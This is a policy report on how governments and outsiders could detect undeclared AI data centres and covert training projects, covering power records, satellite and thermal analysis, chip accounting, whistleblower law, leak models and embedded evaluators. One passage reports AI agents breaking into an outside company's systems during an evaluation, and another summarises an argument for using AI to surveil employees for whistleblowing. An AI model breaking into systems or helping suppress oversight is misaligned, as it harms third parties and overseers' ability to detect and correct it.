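The power company learns about a large data centre before most people do, because the developer has to request a connection long before the chips arrive. The request gives the address and the maximum load, and the company can meter actual use once the site is running. However, the application may be in a shell company's name. Steady, heavy use may suggest training, but a meter can't distinguish one tenant's chips from another's.

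None of the AI disclosure laws in force requires power companies to report any of this, but some electricity laws require part of it to be disclosed for other purposes. For instance, a 2025 Texas law requires customers who request 75 MW or more to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state. The rule is meant to stop developers from reserving power they won't use, but the disclosures could also help officials work out how many sites a company is planning.

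A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183), would go further by requiring reports from the sites themselves. It covers any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 MW that houses AI computing. Operators would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish the reports without confidential commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that an operator could face a penalty once its report was six months late, but the bill doesn't set an amount. The bill was introduced in June and was still with two committees in late November. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and would have to be introduced again.

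This bill's 50 MW threshold is a little too high to catch every training run that brings a developer under the Californian and New York laws. A cluster that completes such a run, at 10²⁶ FLOP, in 100 days draws only 38 MW. A site just under 50 MW would hold about 38,000 H100s, which could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, or about 70% of the total for Grok 4. A threshold of 100 MW, which a separate House bill uses for the cost of grid upgrades, would miss sites with up to twice that computing capacity.

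The EU's reporting threshold is much lower. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report once a year to a European database. That is enough power for about 400 H100s, which could perform just over 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, so the requirement covers any site that could train a model above the AI Act's threshold in that time. Operators report their name and the site's location, floor area and energy use, among other things. The public sees only combined figures, and sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection don't have to report. The officials who run the database focus on energy efficiency, but the Commission could easily let its AI staff search it for large sites run by operators they don't know.

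Under annual reporting, a data centre that opened in January might not report until the following spring, by which time its tenant could have finished four 100-day training runs. Grid connection requests give earlier notice, since a utility often receives them a year or more before the first chip is switched on. But many requests never lead to a building, so an authority that relied on them would have to deal with many false leads.

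A developer can also generate its own electricity, as xAI does with gas turbines for Colossus 2. The operator's duty to report would still apply, but a power company's duty would not cover electricity that never crosses its network. For that electricity, the gas supplier would have the useful records.

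## Finding undeclared computing sites from the outside

A developer that buys through shell companies and generates its own electricity still has to put its chips in a building and get rid of their heat, and outsiders can look for both. They can also count the AI chips produced worldwide and try to locate those that are unaccounted for.

### What a satellite picture shows

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group surveys AI data centres, describes three features that together distinguish it. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units topped with fans, usually on the roof or around the building. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. A substation is normally nearby, and in the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. In China, substations are often indoors, so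 they are harder to recognise.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these features because it also indicates the size of the site. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so more computing needs more cooling. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and width of its fans, and calculate:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

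The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are less certain. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. A site that appears to draw 100 MW might therefore draw 50 MW or 200 MW, enough for about 38,000 or 154,000 H100s. The smaller cluster would need eleven weeks for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and the larger one less than three.

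Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it had another estimate to compare against, the model's prediction was 77% to 118% of that estimate. However, the analysts had tuned the model using the same reference data, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

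Permits and company records provide a check. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit may list their number and power. Forty generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site of about 120 MW. This works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly install much less backup power than they use. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

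### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI's public survey covered 13 large American data centres when it launched in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, or about 15%. TechSpot mistakenly reported this 15% as the share in facilities too obscure for anyone to have noticed.

The survey has grown quickly, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the world's AI compute would be outside the survey, or about ten million H100-equivalents if the world has 50 million.

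Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, covers the United States better than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. An ordinary data centre in Frankfurt could be missing because nobody has catalogued it yet.

The survey also depends heavily on tips. Analysts usually hear about a site from a company announcement, a newspaper, another database or social media, and only then look for it in overhead images. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a New York Times report. They searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of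 Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

This makes the survey a good test of what outsiders can learn about companies that aren't hiding. Its 46% success rate may not apply to concealed sites, because their developers would try to avoid the announcements and news stories that start most searches.

Epoch AI can estimate a site's computing capacity even in less open countries, once it knows where to look. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images and the cooling model, that the Inner Mongolian site has 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as at Colossus 2. A hidden site full of Huawei chips would therefore need much more cooling than an equally capable site with the latest Nvidia chips, and should be easier to spot.

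### Watching a known site

Satellite pictures are particularly good for checking a company's claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken 18 days earlier shows the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by September 2025, but later said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

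Local authorities in Memphis had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, which the study describes as a clear violation. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. Someone had commissioned a flight specifically to take the aerial photographs. Such a flight is easy to arrange in Tennessee, but a hostile state can refuse permission for one.

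Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, according to the study, so a large site is visible from above long before its chips can train anything. The earliest picture of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. But nothing in the picture indicated that the yards were connected to a data centre.

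The study concludes that ordinary satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres, even very large ones, without prior clues to their location, because their buildings can be too generic. It is also expensive. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering all of China would cost at least $144 million and could cost billions. Governments can afford that and have their own satellites, but research groups can't. Starting with places that have suitable power lines would save an analyst a lot of money, but might miss a site with its own generators.

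### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how large a site has to be for outsiders to find it. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into tracking new chips, preventing cheating at monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first if dangerous training runs come to need less compute. Inspectors know where to start at a chip factory or a monitored site, but a hidden site could be anywhere.

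| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else such cooling is found | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

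The last column applies the formula given earlier, at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten round the power to 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a large cooling plant but a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a building the size of a supermarket looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

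Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites that nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months, just below the Californian threshold. A developer with a slightly smaller site could therefore train a model that European law covers without satellite analysts noticing the building.

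Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a developer is trying to hide, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think concealing 100,000, which would draw about 130 MW, would be difficult but not impossible. A cluster of that size could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about two-thirds of Grok 4's training compute. They acknowledge that very little research exists on how well concealment works, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than public research suggests. An analysis published in September 2026 found that underwater sites were a harder option than the alternatives.

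### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW limit rests mainly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier to detect data centres in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are far too few to establish the size at which detection fails. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere between the two. Reliability above 10 MW is also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample included. If there were ten, a classifier that normally misses a quarter of such sites would still have had about a 6% chance of finding them all.

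The sample also consisted of data centres that somebody had already identified. A classifier might do well on those and badly on a building disguised as something else. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and they think more effort could reveal smaller sites.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about automatic detection, which it calls "primarily conceptual at present". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer's result concerns whether a program can recognise a data centre in a picture, while the Federation is considering a search of a whole country. That requires far more pictures and a way to distinguish data centres from the many buildings that resemble them.

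### Heat and electricity

A thermal camera can show whether a data centre is working or still waiting for its chips, which an ordinary picture can't. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a picture of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and claimed that it revealed near-real-time activity inside. But the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and the method's main weakness is that bitcoin machines give off heat just as AI chips do.

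Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to find out when a site has started up. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, and more frequent pictures from orbit could allow such checks in countries where nobody can fly a drone.

A data centre draws a high, steady electrical load around the clock, unlike an office, which uses most of its power during the day. But many other customers have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many sites owned by private companies or located in China. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

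At 1 MW, similar electricity customers also include cold-storage warehouses and large hospitals. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of similar customers.

National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says 30 GW would be about 2.5% of China's average power generation, which implies a total of about 1,200 GW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use roughly 0.01% of that. To find it, an outsider would need records from the local power company, which a hostile state won't hand over.

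Other signals are weaker still. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building's network, so someone monitoring the internet would see little of it. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling compressors, even underground, but only if somebody has placed them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular site.

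### Counting chips

An outsider can add up all the AI chips ever sold and subtract those with a known owner, instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its inventory to specific companies, which leaves 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unexplained, but that figure is a guess, and nobody has done the work.

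If they are right, the hidden stock at the end of 2025 could not have been much larger than a million H100-equivalents. But a million H100s could still perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly seven times the total used to train Grok 4.

Chip accounting works best when combined with satellite images, because the images help limit how large any one hidden site could be, while chip accounting limits how much compute all the hidden sites could have in total. A single site with a million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, more than any known AI data centre, and would be extremely hard to hide. But the same chips could be split among 100 sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what satellites can find.

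The accounting identifies the chips' owners but not their locations, so it can't rule out an undeclared site belonging to a well-known company. It could also list chips under Megaspeed's name after they had left for China. The inventory ends in 2025. The world probably added about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and if 5% of those were unexplained, the share Koopmanschap and Barten estimate for earlier chips, the hidden stock could have grown by another 1.6 million. The inventory also covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon), and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming chips.

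The word "traced" also suggests more precision than the data support. According to the inventory's *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates and evidence from the companies' capital spending. It did not follow the 15.7 million chips to their destinations. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. The accounting is therefore strongest for companies whose published accounts show their purchases, and weakest for the small or secretive buyers that a search for hidden sites would target.

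### Combining methods

One method may find a hidden site that another misses. The chance that at least one method finds the site is 100% minus the product of each method's chance of missing it.

Suppose outsiders use satellite pictures, electricity records and company documents, and each has a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which leaves about a 78% chance that at least one succeeds.

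But the methods probably don't fail independently. A developer careful enough to disguise its building is likely to be careful about its electricity and paperwork as well. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, and each method has a 75% chance of finding them. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 5% chance. The average for each method is still 40%, but the combined result is quite different:

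| Projects | Chance for each method | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All alike, methods independent | 40% | 78% |
| Careless half | 75% | 98% |
| Careful half | 5% | 14% |
| Both halves together | 40% on average | 56% |

These percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. In this example, outsiders would catch almost every careless project but miss six out of seven careful ones, so an average detection rate can be misleading if careful projects are also more dangerous.

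Satellite pictures and power monitoring could both miss the same site, because a developer with its own generators could also choose an ordinary-looking building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an extraordinary amount of electricity. That is true of the physical signals, but the same developer controls both.

Two sources can also be dependent because they share data. Epoch AI uses its survey of data centres to estimate how many chips xAI owns. When it doesn't know which chips a data centre contains, it infers them from its inventory of chip owners. If the survey missed an xAI building, the inventory would probably miss that building's chips as well, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

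### False alarms

Screening buildings produces false alarms, just as screening researchers does. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose a government screens a million buildings in another country, ten of which are undeclared AI sites above 10 MW. If the classifier finds all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag about 1,010 buildings, and 99% of those will be false alarms.

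A cruder method, in which the government flagged every building of modest size with a cooling tower, would be much worse. If 3% of these buildings had one, as in the United States, the list would contain 30,000 buildings.

False alarms about buildings are easier to deal with than false alarms about people, because a satellite can photograph a building again without disturbing anyone. A new high-resolution picture costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, so the government could photograph all 1,010 buildings again for a few million dollars at most. It could also cross off data centres it already knew about.

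If the government had electricity records, it could narrow the list further. Suppose 5% of the innocent buildings on it have a steady load above 10 MW. Keeping only sites with such a load would leave about 50 innocent buildings alongside the ten real sites, so one in six would be real. But if five of the ten real sites generated their own power, this second test would eliminate them. The remaining innocent buildings would include those hardest to distinguish from an AI data centre, such as bitcoin mines, which have the same cooling equipment and steady load.

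Eventually, someone has to look inside the buildings. Sending inspectors to 60 buildings is feasible if the country has agreed to admit them. Otherwise, the government looking for undeclared sites would have to rely on spies or defectors, or make an accusation it couldn't prove.

### The nuclear comparison

Governments have searched for secret nuclear sites for decades, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well they have done. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, and they detected each of the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes any violation that nobody detected.

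The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and newer agreements let inspectors investigate suspicious sites much more easily. AI disclosure laws resemble the early nuclear system in that they depend on what developers choose to declare.

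Even nuclear safeguards, the stronger system, rely on more than remote sensing. National intelligence agencies use satellites and spies to find suspicious sites and tip off the IAEA, which then investigates. No AI agreement yet gives international inspectors a similar right to visit a suspected data centre.

Baker thinks that, with preparation, governments could reduce the main problems of verifying AI treaties to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. They would need secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets, and a limited inspection system, set up early, that they could expand when the political will arrived. He focuses on large-scale training with specialised chips, checked by mechanisms built into them, so his optimism applies more to sites that inspectors can enter than to hidden ones.

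A nuclear test produces sound waves and airborne particles that a worldwide network of 300 sensor stations can detect, but a training run produces nothing similar. Ordinary businesses also buy far more AI chips than nuclear material, so a suspicious data centre is more likely than a suspicious nuclear site to have an innocent explanation. Baker adds that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they give AI's security risks a lower priority, although that could change.

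Time may be the most important difference between detecting secret nuclear programmes and detecting undeclared computing sites. Baker reports that the secret nuclear programmes missed by the early inspections were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Nuclear programmes take years, so inspectors can detect one a year late and still find it before it produces a weapon. A developer with enough chips can complete a major training run in 100 days, but suspected chip diversion has typically taken a year or two to become public.

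### A building, not its use

All of these methods can at best show that a building contains a lot of computing equipment, not what the equipment is doing or for whom.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and undeclared use of known ones as separate problems. Satellite images can help only with hidden data centres, and the report calls them a less robust supplement to other methods even for that. It puts more weight on monitoring the chips themselves and on evidence from staff, such as interviews and whistleblowing.

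Satellites can't detect when a developer moves chips at a well-known site from serving customers to training. The Stargate site in Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. If OpenAI reassigned that tenth to training, the engineers who schedule the site's work would know on the first day, but the site would look the same from above and give off about as much heat as before.

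## What insiders and auditors can reveal

Other insiders besides the engineers who schedule a cluster's work have useful information. Researchers know how good the unreleased model is, the finance department knows how much compute the company rents and from whom, and executives know what the model and compute are for. An authority can get this information only from an employee who decides to speak or an auditor whom the company lets in.

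Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the best ways to detect covert projects. Singapore's fraud case over AI servers began with an anonymous tip. But employees who speak up risk their jobs, and the law protects them only in some circumstances.

### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Suppose an engineer learns that her employer has moved 30,000 H100s from serving customers to training a model it will use only for its own research. The company has broken no law, but she thinks the government should know.

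California's SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a whistleblower who schedules work on a cluster, because its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher at the same company would qualify, but only for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and secrecy alone is neither. An older California law protects all employees, but only if they have reason to believe that someone has broken a law. SB 53 also doesn't protect staff at a start-up that is still acquiring chips, because it applies only once a large training run has begun.

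The employees it does cover get fairly strong protection. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from going to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

The European Union protects more kinds of people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The European Commission's AI Office also opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive counts lawful acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules as breaches, so an employee could argue that this includes arranging training runs to avoid notifying the Commission. The argument would be much weaker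 for a company that was only buying chips, because the AI Act has no rule about that. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, which would be little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired her.

A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and contractors whatever their job. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No federal law requires the engineer's employer to report its build-up, so she would have to argue that the build-up was dangerous. That argument might succeed if she had seen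 the model's test results, but probably not if she had seen only the cluster's schedule.

None of these laws clearly protects a worker who reports a lawful but undisclosed build-up. A new disclosure duty would therefore give employees of dishonest developers a breach to report, as well as producing reports from honest developers. Legislators could instead protect any confidential report to a named authority about a large change in a developer's compute. Companies would object that this would expose their trade secrets, but a supplier's report to the same authority would reveal much of the same information.

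Without legal protection, contracts can keep people quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared.

### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects when their information leads to a successful case. Scher reports that the SEC has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He proposes the program as a model for AI because it combines payment with anonymity and protection from retaliation.

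Paying informants 10 to 30 percent of a fine is a strong incentive only when fines are large. The maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is less than a year's salary for technical staff at Thinking Machines. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. The European maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would produce a strong incentive of €60 million to €180 million, but EU law offers no such reward. A confidential build-up leads to no fine, so an informant would get nothing for reporting it.

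The SEC's own programme could already apply to a developer that lied to investors about its compute. This may matter more as AI companies go public, which Anthropic is preparing to do, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But a company can often stay silent about a cluster without misleading anyone.

Money is a weaker incentive for someone inside a secret state project, who may be risking prison. Scher suggests offering such people and their families asylum.

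### How long a group can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a simple model of leaks in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. His formula for a group of constant size is:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. φ is the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year.

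Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year, from three secrets that came out. In the best known, Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance after about six years. Grimes assumed that up to 30,000 people had known, and chose p so that the model gave a 50% chance of exposure within those six years. The result was about 4 in a million. If 10,000 people know about an AI project, the chance of exposure is then about 4% in one year and 8% over two years.

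A scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI, which about 500 people could have known about, gave a value of p some 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest estimate for his main results, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| People who know | Exposed within two years, at 4 in a million | At 245 in a million (the FBI case) |
|---|---|---|
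| 10,000 | 8% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 5% |

Grimes's estimate of p rests on only three cases, all of them secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that held, so the estimate may be too high. It may also be too low, because Grimes counted nearly everyone at the National Security Agency, and far fewer probably knew about the surveillance. If only 3,000 did, p would be ten times higher. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and decides independently, although one resignation over safety can easily prompt others.

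The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If all of them had known its purpose for three years, the chance of exposure under the model would be about 70%, even at the low value of p. But most of them didn't know what they were building, so N in the formula should count only the people who understand the project. A secret can also reach a rival state long before it reaches the public. Soviet intelligence learned of the project from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, while the public found out only when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

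AI companies appear to leak far more than Grimes's low estimate implies. If each person had a 4 in a million chance of leaking per year, 1,000 people would keep a secret for about 250 years on average. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia reached a newspaper before the chips were running. Banks, suppliers and landlords learn about commercial deals, and people who disclose them seldom go to prison. Grimes's model is better for comparing projects than for predicting when one will leak. When the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of people who know, so cutting that number by 90% cuts the risk by about 90%.

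### Could a large AI project stay secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* sets out the case that a project to build superintelligence couldn't be kept secret. The project would need a huge workforce, and somebody would talk. Foreign spies would probably discover it anyway, which weakens a government's reasons for hiding it. A company might need customers to use its latest model so that it could improve the next one, and it would have to keep raising money, which is easier with a product to show.

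The post treats these objections as reasonable but not decisive. A company could pay for a secret project by selling weaker models, and a government that was convinced could fund one directly. The post's guess is that the project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. For comparison, it notes that private investors paid about $54 billion for the Gorgon gas project in Australia.

The author's main argument is that if AI agents did most of the research, a few senior scientists could direct thousands of them, and far fewer people would need to know how fast the work was going. By Grimes's formula, cutting the number who know from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the risk of exposure within two years from 8% to 0.08%. A company can monitor its agents completely and erase their memories, which it can't do to people. It could also use AI to watch its remaining employees for signs that they might blow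 the whistle. One reviewer doubted that AI companies would treat their staff that way or could reorganise so quickly. The author replied that they could if their leaders wanted to.

Agents may be more likely to expose a secret project than this argument assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. The attack led to outside investigations of what the agents had been doing. A project that relied on thousands of similar agents would risk drawing similar attention.

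An employee who spoke out would also have to convince people. The author expects the public to dismiss a post claiming that a company's AI had massively sped up research, because people in the industry make such claims all the time. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as model outputs, logs or internal correspondence, and the author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers' credibility. To prove a build-up of compute, a rental contract or cluster usage records might be better evidence than anything about the model, because an authority could check them with the cloud provider.

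The author concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". That seems about right for a private company. Hiding the chips for years would be hard, but hiding a model's capabilities for a few months is much easier, and companies routinely do it. If 1,000 people know the secret for six months, even the high value of p gives only about a 10% chance of exposure.

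### The White House accord

An auditor can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk reporting them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

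On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The auditors' job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. A company could pass such an audit without telling its auditor how many chips it had ordered. The audits will also be difficult to compare because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

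### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

Two of the companies had separately promised more. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this with "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedding evaluators inside AI companies would improve outside testing. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using it internally, often long before then. Embedding also helps with early notice, because an evaluator who works inside the company can learn that an unreleased model exists.

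Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly criticise those redactions. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

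OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's pilot will put six people inside the company for four months (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), so its reports can't be due before the spring. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods.

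| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | METR drew conclusions from training compute in a separate study | Not on OpenAI's published list of what assessors receive |
| Training plans | METR saw estimates of how models are progressing, in the same study | Data from selected runs; the list doesn't mention future ones |
| Internal models | Similar access to Anthropic's risk teams, but not to model architecture | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints (versions saved during training) |
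| Staff | Can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in defined categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo's conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about an unreported cluster could hardly use that route. Assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that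 OpenAI refused.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. The programme also focuses on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch them, so assessors would notice a build-up of compute only by accident.

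### What METR found

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can reveal. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, in a study that was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers.

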